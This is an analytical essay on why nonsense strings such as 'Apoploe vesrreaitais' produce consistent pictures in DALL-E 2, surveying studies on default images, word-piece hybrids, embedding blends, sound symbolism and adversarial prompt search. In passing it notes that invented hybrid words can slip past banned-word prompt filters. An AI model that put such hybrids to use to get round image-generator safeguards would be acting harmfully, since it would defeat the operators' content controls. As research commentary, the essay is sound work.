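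The perfect record therefore rules out luck as the reason the pictures showed birds. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has a real and repeatable effect on DALL-E 2, but the choice of string could still have been lucky, since it may be an arbitrary string that the model happens to associate with birds.

### Default pictures

How many nonwords yield bird-like images depends on what a generator does with prompts it can't interpret. Simonen and colleagues use "default images" to mean pictures that turn up, with small variations, for many unrelated prompts. They began with 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognize, including invented names, corrupted words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, words in Finnish and Tagalog, abbreviations, and glitch tokens (token-list entries on which models behave strangely). They looked up each prompt in a search tool for 5.8 billion captioned images, seeking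 ones that were absent or rare. Midjourney drew four pictures for each prompt, and two of the researchers sorted all 520 by eye and found ten default images. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

This manual study probably exaggerates the effect. Every run used the same seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which a picture starts. If the prompt contributes little, the shared noise alone will make the pictures similar. When the researchers changed the seed, the same prompt gave a different default picture that shared only some of the motifs.

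Their larger study used pictures that Midjourney users had made, mostly with random seeds. It covered prompts of up to 25 characters from July 2022 to March 2025, which came to 189,432 prompts and 757,728 pictures. The analysis had three stages:

1. Compute a CLIP embedding for each picture and group the pictures whose embeddings nearly coincide, using a cosine distance of 0.1 as the cut-off.
2. Discard any group in which a single word occurs in half or more of the prompts.
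3. Discard any group whose prompts are similar in meaning, as a separate text model measures it.

That left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, a little under 5% of the total. None of the ten defaults from the manual study appeared among them, which the researchers attribute to the random seeds. They warn against reading the percentage as a rate for Midjourney as a whole, since it depends on the filters. It may overstate how often the model fails, because a portrait can be a reasonable result for two unrelated invented names, and it may well understate the rate for gibberish, because most of the users were typing real words. In early trials, random character strings often triggered default images, but the researchers excluded such strings from the analysis to focus on prompts that someone might use in earnest.

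The study weakens one piece of evidence for the hidden vocabulary, that the bird string kept its effect in different styles. Simonen and colleagues found that default images also persist across styles. "Kinkku", the Finnish word for ham, produced a default image, and its motifs remained when they added "in the style of cubism" or "oil on canvas". So persistence across styles doesn't show whether a string works as a word or triggers a default image.

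Midjourney's default pictures mostly showed human figures, usually women, with plants and animals, "especially birds". If DALL-E 2 had similar defaults, quite a large share of nonwords could have produced birds. But the defaults differed even between major versions of Midjourney, and nobody has done the same survey for DALL-E 2.

Simonen and colleagues point out that several unrelated prompts led to versions of the same default image, whereas Daras and Dimakis associated particular strings with particular things. DALL-E 2 gave vegetables for one nonword, seafood for another and birds for a third. A single default image can't explain that, but a set of ten or twenty could, if each nonword produced one of them more or less by accident. In that case, many other nonwords should also give birds. Too few examples have been published to tell whether they do.

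Default pictures probably come from the training data. *DIMCIM* (2025), a benchmark, tested this with a model trained on a known collection of images. It compared how often particular attributes of bowls and birds appeared in the training images with how often the model drew them when the prompt didn't mention any. The two frequencies were highly correlated, with some outliers. The prompts were ordinary English and left only some details open, but it seems reasonable to expect the same pattern when a prompt leaves everything open.

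Better understanding of prompts doesn't remove defaults of this kind. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested four generators on neutral prompts and scored the pictures for stereotypes from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures and still had the highest stereotype score, 3.49. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows the same model drawing "marriage" with rings and hearts in each of three attempts, and "freedom" with open arms or released birds. Other models drew the same words differently. The model surely learned the word "freedom" in training, so a recurring subject such as birds can reflect a model's defaults even when the prompt has a meaning.

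### Loops between pictures and captions

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) later ran a procedure related to re-prompting in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture, and LLaVA, a model that describes images, wrote a caption of at most 50 words, which became the next prompt. The researchers started from 100 deliberately varied prompts and ran each at seven settings of the captioner's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. This produced 700 loops of 100 steps each.

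The loops lost their original subjects quickly. One began with a prime minister working on a peace deal, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The size of the change from one caption to the next levelled off by about step 20. The researchers grouped all 700 final captions into 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

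The number 12 is a rough estimate from a rule of thumb for choosing how many groups to make. The same rule gave between 14 and 20 groups when the researchers analysed each temperature separately, though the whole collection can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign that the different temperatures produced much the same motifs. That seems right, but 12 is not a reliable count of the pictures a model falls back on.

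Hintze and colleagues tested whether this was specific to one pair of models by running 40 loops for each combination of four image generators and four captioners. All the combinations settled on generic pictures. The choice of captioner accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from step to step, and the choice of image generator for 0.2%. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes another loop that settled even faster, with the similarity between successive pictures generally above 0.75 from the second round onwards.

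According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, loops of up to 1,000 steps became consistent after about 100 steps, but sometimes switched to a different generic motif several hundred steps later. Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training data, since the models learned from the kinds of pictures people tend to take.

These loops support the general idea that generators drift towards common pictures when nothing holds them to a particular subject. They are only indirect evidence about DALL-E 2's gibberish, because their prompts were always readable English and the captioner influenced the drift more than the image generator did. Daras and Dimakis also made only one pass, and they read the letters in the picture instead of describing it.

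Default pictures can explain why a nonword gives a coherent and repeatable picture, but they don't explain why one nonword gives birds and another vegetables, except by accident. There are signs that the difference isn't accidental. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* reports that removing single characters from the gibberish words seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways. If a nonword only triggered a default picture, there would be no reason for particular letters to have particular effects.

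## The view that nonwords work through pieces and shapes of real words

If removing one letter from a gibberish word changes its pictures in a particular way, the model must be responding to the spelling. DALL-E 2 may have treated a nonword much as it would a rare or misspelled word. The nonword's tokens also occur in real words, and its form may resemble a known kind of word, such as a Latin species name. On this view, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" had no meaning of its own, and the pictures of birds came from real words that look like it.

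The effect of removing a letter fits this view well. BPE splits the changed string from scratch, so one deletion can replace several tokens. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, "lower" splits into "low" and "er". Without the "w", BPE can't use the token "low" and has to use smaller pieces that have no particular connection with it. The token explanation therefore predicts the letter effect, although The Conversation mentions the effect as a sign that the explanation is incomplete.

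### Two families of birds

Raphaël Millière of Columbia University worked out the token explanation in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. He ran the bird string through CLIP's version of BPE and found that "Apoploe" shares opening tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families, swifts and weavers. "Apoploe" starts with the "apo" of Apodidae and continues with the "plo" of Ploceidae. Millière thought this overlap might be at least part of the reason the string produced birds.

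Such fragments plausibly carry some meaning. BPE gives common words their own tokens, so a fragment like "apo" will mostly have appeared in CLIP's training data as part of less common words. These include scientific names, which often appear in captions of wildlife photos. But "apo" also begins "apothecary" and "apostrophe", so one fragment should be a weak clue at best.

In published counts for DALL-E 2, "Apodidae" alone produced a bird in about 1 picture in 10, while "Apodidae Ploceidae" produced birds in 10 out of 10, as did the Apoploe string. The samples are small, so the true rates are uncertain, but if the two real-word prompts worked equally well, a gap this wide would appear only about once in 10,000 tries.

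The first count rules out the simplest version of the explanation, also given in The Conversation, that "Apoploe" works because it resembles "Apodidae". The real name mostly failed, so an imperfect copy of it shouldn't succeed every time. The second count supports Millière's version, in which the string contains pieces of both names.

Adding "Ploceidae" had a surprisingly large effect. A rate of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9. Even if the true rate for the pair is only 90%, its odds are 9 to 1, or 81 times higher. "Ploceidae" may be a much stronger clue than "Apodidae", or two family names in a row may suggest zoology more clearly than either does alone. A count for "Ploceidae" by itself would help decide between these explanations. If it also came to 10 in 10, the "apo" in "Apoploe" might be irrelevant.

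The equal scores for the real pair and the nonword also don't show that the two prompts work in the same way. Both scores are at the maximum, which any prompt that reliably gives birds would reach, including "bird". A better test would keep the opening tokens of "Apoploe" and change the rest, and then do the reverse. The explanation doesn't account for "vesrreaitais", which has 12 of the string's 19 letters. It would be useful to know whether the prompt still gives birds without it.

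### Hybrids of real words

Millière's own experiments are better evidence that pieces of words can produce a picture, because he chose the pieces in advance. He took words for the same concept in several languages and joined parts of them. For example, he combined the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds ("uccelli", "oiseaux", "Vögel" and "pájaros") into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds.

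Millière did the same for nine more concepts, including rabbits ("coniglapkaninc"), lizards ("eidelucertlagarzard"), cliffs, aeroplanes and education. He describes the samples as highly consistent and says he did not pick them for their quality. He doesn't give success rates, so nobody can compare his hybrids numerically with the strings from Daras and Dimakis. But unlike Daras and Dimakis, he decided what each string should produce before he saw the pictures.

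Some of the hybrids are easier to interpret than others. "Insekafetti", for bugs, begins like "insect" in several languages, and "educbildacion" is close to "education". If DALL-E 2 can interpret a bad misspelling, it can interpret these. "Uccoisegeljaros" is more convincing because most readers would not recognise a word for "bird" in it.

The token explanation is probably too narrow in its strict form, which requires a nonword to contain exactly the tokens of the real words. Millière made two more hybrid bird words, "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", by cutting the source words at arbitrary points instead of at token boundaries, and they worked just as well. This suggests that CLIP's encoder can recognise a word when some of its tokens are missing or changed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because BPE may recover some of the original tokens when it splits the new string.

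Millière then put hybrids into English sentences, with what he calls "some success". One prompt was "eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling, digital art", meaning a lizard eating a butterfly. It has the same form as the prompt about birds eating bugs, which Daras and Dimakis took as a sign that their strings combined like words. So strings that a person assembled can combine too. Millière also warns that services cannot rely on lists of forbidden words to filter prompts.

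The same mechanism could explain some matches between drawn and typed text without a hidden vocabulary. DALL-E 2 often misspelled the words it drew, and a misspelled word keeps some pieces of the correct one. If the model drew "airplane" with a few letters wrong, typing that misspelling back in should often produce images of airplanes.

"Vicootes" is harder to explain this way because it has little in common with "vegetables" apart from its first and last letters. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is harder still. The two Latin names may explain why DALL-E 2 produced birds from that prompt, but not why it drew those letters in a picture of two farmers. Presumably the lettering was close to random and contained pieces of bird names by chance.

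### Strings that resemble a kind of word

A nonword can also work without containing any recognisable piece of a particular word. Millière tried invented names that only have the general look of a category:

- Pseudo-Latin in the style of species names gave living organisms.
- "Vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen" have the look of medicine names, which Millière lists as another category that works easily.
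- "Woldenbüchel" gave a German or Austrian village, "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town and "Beaussoncour" a historic French one.

He attributes this to letter combinations that are common in the words of a certain field or language. English has no word "Woldenbüchel", but many German place names contain parts like it. (The distinction from hybrids is blurred here, since "-büchel" does occur in real place names. Millière himself wonders where the boundary lies.)

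A nonword's form alone gives a broad category, and pieces of real words can narrow it down. Millière combined the two by adding Latin endings to English words. "Watosus swimensis" gave aquatic animals, "cutiosus adorablensis" gave cute mammals, and "flyosus wingensis" gave flying insects. The pieces in the last prompt mean only "fly" and "wing", which would suit a bird equally well.

This seems to describe the bird string well too. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has two words and an ending that could pass for Latin. If that form suggests an animal, "apo" and "plo" only have to favour birds over other animals. The "bugs" string produced a mixture of insects and other creatures, which is roughly what we would expect if its form suggested a species and its pieces only weakly indicated which one.

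"Crungus," a prompt from the summer of 2022, is probably the best-known example of a nonword that works through its form. According to IFLScience, the comedian Guy Kelly typed the word into an openly available image generator, apparently DALL-E mini, which drew a monster. The word kept producing much the same monster, so internet users treated the Crungus as a newly discovered creature.

Kelly told IFLScience that he enjoyed inventing names that "evoke feelings of a thing", and he was deliberately trying ones that sounded to him like a monster. So the result may show that a person and a model trained on human captions associate the same letters with similar things, which would be much less strange than the model having a private name for a creature.

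*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* proposes a more detailed explanation for "crungus". The "cr-" recalls "crash", "crush" and "crumble", the "-ung-" recalls "grungy", "fungus" and "dungeon", and the "-us" recalls Latin species names. Together, these associations would lead the text encoder to a region that corresponds to a dirty, unpleasant creature. This is plausible, but such examples are easy to choose after the fact. "Cr-" also begins "cream" and "crystal", and "-ung-" is in "young". The explanation would be stronger if changing one part at a time changed the creature as predicted, for example if removing the "cr-" made it less aggressive.

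### What carried over to DALL-E mini

If nonwords work through real words, they should work on other models that learned those words. Millière tried many of his on DALL-E mini, which despite its name is quite different from DALL-E 2. It isn't a diffusion model, its developers trained it on other data, and it uses another tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Many of the hybrids still worked, as did English blends such as "creepooky" (creepy and spooky) and "happeerful" (happy and cheerful). Others gave something else:

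| Nonword | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizards | houses |
| Beaussoncour | historic French town | French-looking portraits in a 17th-century style |

The nonwords that worked in both models support the explanation from real words. Both models were trained on captions containing words such as "mariposa", whereas there would be no reason to expect a code specific to DALL-E 2 to work in another model. These results also count against a strict version of the token explanation, because the two tokenizers may split the same nonword in different places.

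A hybrid of familiar words does not always mean what its parts mean. The two butterfly words use almost the same parts in a different order, yet one of them produced images of mushrooms. Millière concedes that it is difficult to predict how a given model will respond to a hybrid.

He suggests that the houses may be a different kind of success. "Voiscellpajaraux" looks French, and so did the houses, so DALL-E mini may have responded to the word's general look instead of the bird names inside it. That could be right, but it has the same weakness as changing "birds" to "something that flies" in the original study. If both birds and French houses count as successes for one string, the explanation becomes very hard to refute. To test it, someone would have to predict, before seeing the pictures, whether a model will respond to a string's general look or to the words inside it.

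Millière also noticed that some hybrids worked only on DALL-E 2, while none seemed to work only on DALL-E mini. He thinks larger models may respond to hybrids more readily because they learn stronger links between pictures and pieces of words. But if he developed the strings on DALL-E 2 and then tried the successful ones on DALL-E mini, he would have found this pattern even if the two models were equally responsive.

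### How one string could mean "bird or insect"

Pieces of words could also explain why the bird string sometimes produced flying insects when Daras and Dimakis added a style to the prompt. The string's embedding may lie between the regions for birds and for insects, so that the generator draws either or a mixture, without the string meaning "something that flies".

Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, measured how often this kind of mixing happens. They used Stable Diffusion, a generator with openly available weights and a CLIP text encoder. This allowed them to change the embeddings directly instead of looking for a suitable prompt. The experiment went as follows:

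1. Choose 1,000 common nouns that are easy to picture, and draw 1,000 random pairs from them.
2. Compute the embedding of "a photo of a …" for each noun in a pair.
3. Mix the two embeddings in a proportion r, chosen at random from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
4. Generate ten pictures from the mixture.
5. Use CLIP to judge which of the two concepts each picture shows.

The mixture is a weighted average,

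e = r·e(A) + (1 − r)·e(B)

so that r = 0.5 gives the midpoint. For step 5, the researchers needed to know how high the cosine between a picture and a noun must be before the picture counts as showing the noun. They compared 10,000 pictures with the right noun and with a wrong one, and the value that best separated the two groups was 0.15.

They counted a pair as blended if at least two of the ten pictures each showed both concepts, A and B. They also used a looser measure, which required at least two pictures showing A and at least two showing B, but not necessarily the same pictures.

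| Share of A in the mixture | Pairs tested | Both in the same picture | Both somewhere in the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 14% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 112 | 35% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 116 | 62% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 125 | 42% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 113 | 26% | 27% |

At the midpoint, 62% of pairs produced at least two pictures with both concepts. Over all nine proportions, the figure was 39%.

Some blends put both things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave, while others gave one thing the texture of the other, such as an armoured spider. The researchers suspect that a shared scene is more likely when people often photograph the two things together, as with birds and insects.

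The percentages probably include some false detections. At a share of 0.9, only a tenth of the mixture comes from B, yet CLIP found B in at least two pictures for 27% of the pairs. Stable Diffusion may be that sensitive to a small share, but CLIP may also have detected B in pictures that didn't contain it. If it wrongly detected a concept in 8% of pictures, it would find that concept in two or more of ten pictures about 19% of the time. *Investigating Conceptual Blending* doesn't report the same measure for an unmixed noun, which would show the size of this error. But errors of this size can't explain the rise to 86% at the midpoint.

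The looser measure is the relevant one for "bird or insect", since nobody claimed that DALL-E 2 drew birds and insects fused together. A small calculation shows how a style could tip the balance. Give "bird" the embedding (1, 0) and "insect" (0, 1), and suppose that a nonword lands at (0.6, 0.4). Its cosines are

bird: 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.83
insect: 0.4 / √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.55

and the generator should mostly draw birds. If a phrase such as "3D render" moves the embedding by only 0.2 in each direction, to (0.4, 0.6), the two values change places and insects become more likely. The word "bird" itself, at (1, 0), would move to (0.8, 0.2) and still be clearly a bird. A string in an in-between position is therefore much easier to push into another meaning than a real word is. This would also explain why "Vicootes" gave vegetables only in some contexts.

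If the bird string is a mixture of "bird" and "insect", it should produce images of birds, insects and perhaps some odd combinations of the two, but no other flying things, though nobody seems to have checked this.

The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about typed nonwords, because Matsuhira and colleagues created the in-between embeddings by arithmetic. It shows what a generator draws from embeddings in those positions, but not that CLIP puts ordinary nonwords there.

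The researchers then tested 242 nonwords, including "calve", which sounds like "calf" and "cave", and "broin", which sounds like "brain" and "bone". Depending on the method, between 55% and 71% gave blends of their two nearest real words. But the researchers had replaced CLIP's text encoder with one they had trained to place nonwords near similar-sounding words. They had also left out nonwords that were much closer to one real word than to another. The result shows that someone can build a system that treats nonwords as blends, but it doesn't show whether DALL-E 2 treated them that way. DALL-E 2's tendency to draw both senses of "bat" in one picture makes this more plausible.

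### Sound symbolism

Individual letters might matter as well as pieces and forms of identifiable words. Most people, when asked which of two shapes is "kiki" and which is "bouba", choose "kiki" for the jagged shape and "bouba" for the rounded one. In one well-known study, 95% did. Psychologists call such links between sound and meaning sound symbolism. If image generators have them too, even a nonword without any piece of a real word could influence a picture.

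Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, tested this with 648 nonwords. They divided letters into a sharp group (p, t, k, s, h, x, e, i) and a round group (b, d, g, m, n, l, o, u), based on earlier research with people, and allowed "a" in both. Each nonword uses letters from only one group and has three consonant-vowel syllables, the third repeating the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". Six consonants and three vowels give 18 possible syllables per group. Only the first two syllables can vary, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 nonwords in each group.

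They then needed to measure how sharp or round a nonword was for the model. They chose ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "plump" and "smooth". They scaled all the embeddings to length 1, added up those of the sharp adjectives and subtracted those of the round ones. The result is a direction that runs from round to sharp:

d = Σ e(sharp adjectives) − Σ e(round adjectives)

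score(nonword) = cos(e(nonword), d)

Suppose, using invented numbers and one adjective of each kind, that "spiky" is (0.8, 0.6) and "round" is (0, 1). Then d = (0.8, −0.4). A nonword at (0.6, 0.8) scores about 0.18 and one at (0.28, 0.96) scores about −0.18, so the first is sharper.

For CLIP, the researchers scored the text embedding of "a 3D rendering of a … shaped object" with the nonword filled in. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 50 pictures from the same prompt, embedded them with CLIP's image encoder and scored the average. They reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sharp nonword scores higher than a randomly chosen round one. CLIP reached 0.77 and Stable Diffusion 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5.

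These effects are clear but not strong, since about a quarter of the pairs came out in the wrong order. Three other image generators scored lower, at 0.59 to 0.63, but those scores are noisier because the researchers made only one picture per nonword.

A measurement without CLIP is valuable because CLIP is part of the generator and is also used to evaluate its pictures. Alper and Averbuch-Elor ran a standard corner-detection program on the 32,400 pictures from Stable Diffusion. Pictures generated from sharp nonwords had an average of 12.75 corners, and those from round nonwords had 11.47. With so many pictures, the difference is far too consistent to be luck, but it is only about one corner per picture.

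In a user study, people had trouble matching two pictures to the nonwords used to generate them. For "kiki" and "bouba", 100 participants were right 73% of the time. For random pairs from the 648 nonwords, 75 participants were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The estimated success probabilities were higher, at 89% and 78%, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and questions. The raw figures are the better guide to what someone would notice when looking at the pictures.

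Two studies from Leiden University then cast doubt on the effect. Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, reversed the task to make it more like the experiments with people. They showed four models 17 pairs of jagged and curved shapes and measured which syllables or nonwords fitted each shape best. ViLT and BLIP2 showed no effect. CLIP and GPT-4o chose single syllables in the expected way, but CLIP's effect was no longer significant when the researchers considered the probabilities of all the syllables instead of just the top choice. When GPT-4o could make up two-syllable words, it produced "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, about equally often for jagged and curved shapes.

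In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) repeated the test on two versions of CLIP with ten prompts and more nonwords, including ones built by Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method. A model had to match both shapes in a pair to get credit. The models succeeded about 80% of the time with real adjectives, so they could do the task, but they were mostly at chance with nonwords. A second test, which examined which parts of an image most affected its match with a word, didn't show the effect either.

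These results don't flatly contradict the earlier ones, because the tests ran in opposite directions. The Leiden researchers started from a simple outline and looked for the best label, whereas Alper and Averbuch-Elor started from a nonword and looked at its embedding or its pictures, which is the direction that matters for prompts. The Leiden test may also miss a weak preference. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the models mostly chose the same few labels whatever the image, and a slight tendency towards sharp or round won't change the top label when it is far ahead. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Verhoef and colleagues also looked at all the probabilities.

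The models also differed in size. The CLIP in the 2024 study has about 151 million parameters in total, while the text encoder alone in Alper and Averbuch-Elor's Stable Diffusion has 340 million. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) found that performance on sound symbolism depended heavily on model size, and that models did better at linking sound to size than to shape. A weak effect that appears only in larger models would fit most of these results, but nobody has tested the same models with both methods.

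It is also unclear whether the effect has anything to do with sound. Iida and Funakura (2024), in *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models*, applied Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method to Japanese models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the effect did not appear in those models, even though Japanese speakers show it more strongly than speakers of 25 other languages. A likely reason is that the letter "p", which counts as sharp in the test, occurs in Japanese words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby). A model that learned from those words would associate "p" with roundness. The Japanese result is suggestive at most, because the embeddings of the test's sharp and round adjectives were too similar to give a reliable direction.

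Alper and Averbuch-Elor's own results also support this view. They applied their score to four models trained only on text. The two larger ones reached 0.76 and 0.74, about the same as CLIP, and the two smaller ones were close to chance. Apparently, a model can learn from text alone that some spellings go with sharp things. The researchers also noticed that nonwords resembling English words often produced pictures of the objects those words name.

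Resemblances to real words are hard to exclude. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) built 2,930 nonwords for similar tests and removed candidates that matched dictionary entries in English, French, Japanese or Korean. This filter catches real words, but not nonwords one letter away from them. The problem matters less for the hidden vocabulary question than for psychology, because a link that depends on similar-looking words is still a link between spelling and pictures, and it is what the explanation from real words predicts.

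Either way, a preference for sharp or round shapes is too weak and too general to explain why the bird string produced birds ten times in ten. It might make an object slightly more angular, and it may have contributed to the look of the Crungus. If real words explain the birds, they must do so almost entirely through the string's pieces and its Latin form.

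## The view that unreadable prompts are points found in embedding space

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that strings such as "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which made DALL-E 2 draw birds, were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder. An adversarial example is an input that makes a model respond as though it had received something quite different, and researchers usually find one by searching for it. If so, the string's embedding lies close to that of "bird", and the later stages of DALL-E 2 draw birds from any embedding in that area. Daras and Dimakis could not measure the distance because they had only black-box access, but they suggested that white-box attacks on CLIP could produce absurd prompts for chosen pictures.

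Finding that a string lies close to "bird" wouldn't settle the dispute, because the other explanations predict this too. A true word for birds would lie near "bird", and so would a string made from pieces of bird names. Under the conjecture, a string could lie there even if the model had never drawn it, been trained on it or used it for anything, because there are so many possible strings that some would be close by chance. CLIP's original list of 49,152 tokens allows 49,152⁸ sequences of eight tokens, or about 3 × 10³⁷. If only one in a billion billion lay close to "bird", there would still be about 3 × 10¹⁹ such strings.

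The conjecture therefore predicts that unreadable prompts exist for almost any target, and that someone with access to the encoder can find them. But it doesn't easily explain how Daras and Dimakis found theirs by typing in bits of garbled lettering. If such strings were as rare as one in a billion billion, the two would never have come across one. To account for the discovery, the conjecture has to be combined with one of the earlier explanations. Either strings near "bird" are fairly common, as they would be if birds were one of DALL-E 2's default pictures, or the spelling helped.

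### Learning a new word from photographs

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, showed how to add a word to an image generator without changing its weights. The generator's text encoder first looks up an embedding for each token in a table, then computes a representation of the whole text from those embeddings. Their method, textual inversion, learns one new table entry for a pseudo-word, written S*.

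They needed three to five photographs of the thing that S* should stand for, such as a particular teapot. The new embedding v* is the one that minimises the model's average error on those photographs:

v* = argmin over v of E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖² ]

This is the usual training error of a diffusion model, the gap between the added noise ε and the noise the network ε_θ predicts. The input z_t is a compressed and noisy version of one of the photographs, and t is the step number. The term c(y) is the text encoder's output for a neutral prompt such as "A photo of S*", where v is the table entry for S*. Ordinary training reduces the error by changing the model's weights, but textual inversion changes only v.

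The researchers started v at the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture", and optimised it for 5,000 steps. They compared the results with pictures generated from captions of up to 30 words, which paid workers had written so that an artist could recreate the object. The captions gave the most prominent features but missed details such as a teapot's colour pattern. The single pseudo-word captured many of those details.

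S* also worked in new sentences. Although training had only rewarded reconstructing the photographs, the generator could put the learned object on an album cover or show a learned bowl holding food. So S* has a stable effect, keeps it across sentences and combines with other words, which are three of the four properties a hidden vocabulary would need. But the model had no such word until Gal and colleagues made it.

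However, textual inversion doesn't show that a typed string could do the same. The learned embedding can lie anywhere between the entries in the table, so it may be a point that nobody can type into a prompt box. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on recovering prompts from images, notes that optimised embeddings often lie in regions that match no valid token.

Daras and Dimakis left open whether Imagen, a generator that takes its text embeddings from a language model instead of CLIP, had a similar vocabulary. Gal and colleagues' generator also used a text encoder other than CLIP, in their case BERT, so usable points in embedding space are not unique to CLIP. Their experiment doesn't show how Imagen responds to typed gibberish, though.

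### Searching among real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, came much closer to testing the conjecture, because their method finds prompts that a person can type. Their algorithm, PEZ, looks for a sequence of tokens P whose text embedding matches the embedding of a target picture x. It minimises

L(P, x) = 1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

where f is CLIP's text encoder and g its image encoder. A perfect match would give a loss of 0.

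A gradient shows which small change to a list of numbers would reduce the loss, but tokens come from a fixed set, so there is usually no token at the changed position. PEZ gets around this by keeping an unrounded copy of the prompt. At each step, it rounds the copy to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded copy.

A toy example shows why the copy helps. Suppose there are two tokens, at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step adds 0.1. An algorithm that rounds its value after every step goes from 0 to 0.1 and back to 0 each time, so it never reaches 1. PEZ adds up the steps in the copy, which reaches 0.6 after six steps. That rounds to 1, so the prompt changes.

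Wen and colleagues ran their search for 3,000 steps on each of 400 pictures, 100 from each of four collections. They gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 2, which has the same text encoder as the CLIP model they used for the search. They then used a larger CLIP model, which played no part in the search, to measure how similar the new pictures were to the originals. For comparison, they also tested prompts from CLIP Interrogator, which writes a caption and adds fitting phrases from a large collection, and a "soft prompt" made of eight embeddings that need not match any token.

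| Prompt | Web images | Everyday photos | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ, 8 tokens | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator, about 77 tokens | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator, 8 tokens | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt, 8 embeddings | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

The first row supports the conjecture's main prediction. For more or less any picture, a search can find a short and often strange prompt that produces something similar. The researchers could also combine these prompts. When they joined a prompt for painted horses on a beach to one for a sunset in a forest, Stable Diffusion drew a scene with elements of both.

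But Wen and colleagues describe these prompts as a mix of real words and non-word sequences, with much of the information in the real words. A prompt for a picture of a campfire under the stars contained "milkyway" and "campfire", while "Apoploe vesrreaitais" contains nothing so obvious.

The soft prompts gave the worst pictures, even though the generator had the same text encoder. Eight unrestricted embeddings can do anything that eight tokens can, so a good search should match CLIP's target at least as closely with them. Longer PEZ prompts had a milder version of the problem, in that they kept reducing the loss on CLIP but the pictures were best at about 16 tokens. The likely reason is overfitting. A search with more freedom finds points that score well on CLIP's measure for reasons that have little to do with the picture. Those points are adversarial in the full sense, and restricting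 the search to a few real tokens seems to keep it away from many of them.

In a single example, a prompt that Wen and colleagues found with PEZ also reproduced the intended picture in Midjourney, a different image generator. Their figures for transfer between models come from language models. They searched for prompts that would help GPT-2 Large judge whether a text was positive or negative, picked the five best, and tried them on four larger models. Accuracy on GPT-2 Large rose from 80.8% with a bare template to 88.1%. On OPT-6.7B, a model from another developer, it rose from 58.7% to 72.4%, and on the other three models it rose by between 5 and 11 percentage points. These figures are for a version of PEZ that slightly favors fluent text, whose prompts transferred better than those from the version that doesn't. There is no reason to expect a quirk of GPT-2 to help OPT, so the prompts must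 use something that the models share.

### Why the search produces odd text

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, argue that searches of this kind favour odd text for a simple mathematical reason. The goal is a text T that makes the image I as probable as possible. By Bayes' theorem,

P(I | T) = P(I) · P(T | I) / P(T)

P(I) is the same for every text, so the best T has the highest ratio P(T | I) / P(T). The ratio is higher for texts that describe the image and for texts that are rare in general.

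Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain caption has a probability of 10⁻⁶ given a bird photo and 10⁻⁹ among texts in general, for a ratio of 1,000. A garbled string has probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, for a ratio of 10,000. A search for the highest ratio would pick the string, although it is a million times less likely than the caption as a description of the photo. The argument fits PEZ only roughly, since PEZ uses cosine similarity rather than these probabilities, but it explains why an unreadable result need not reflect anything private in the model.

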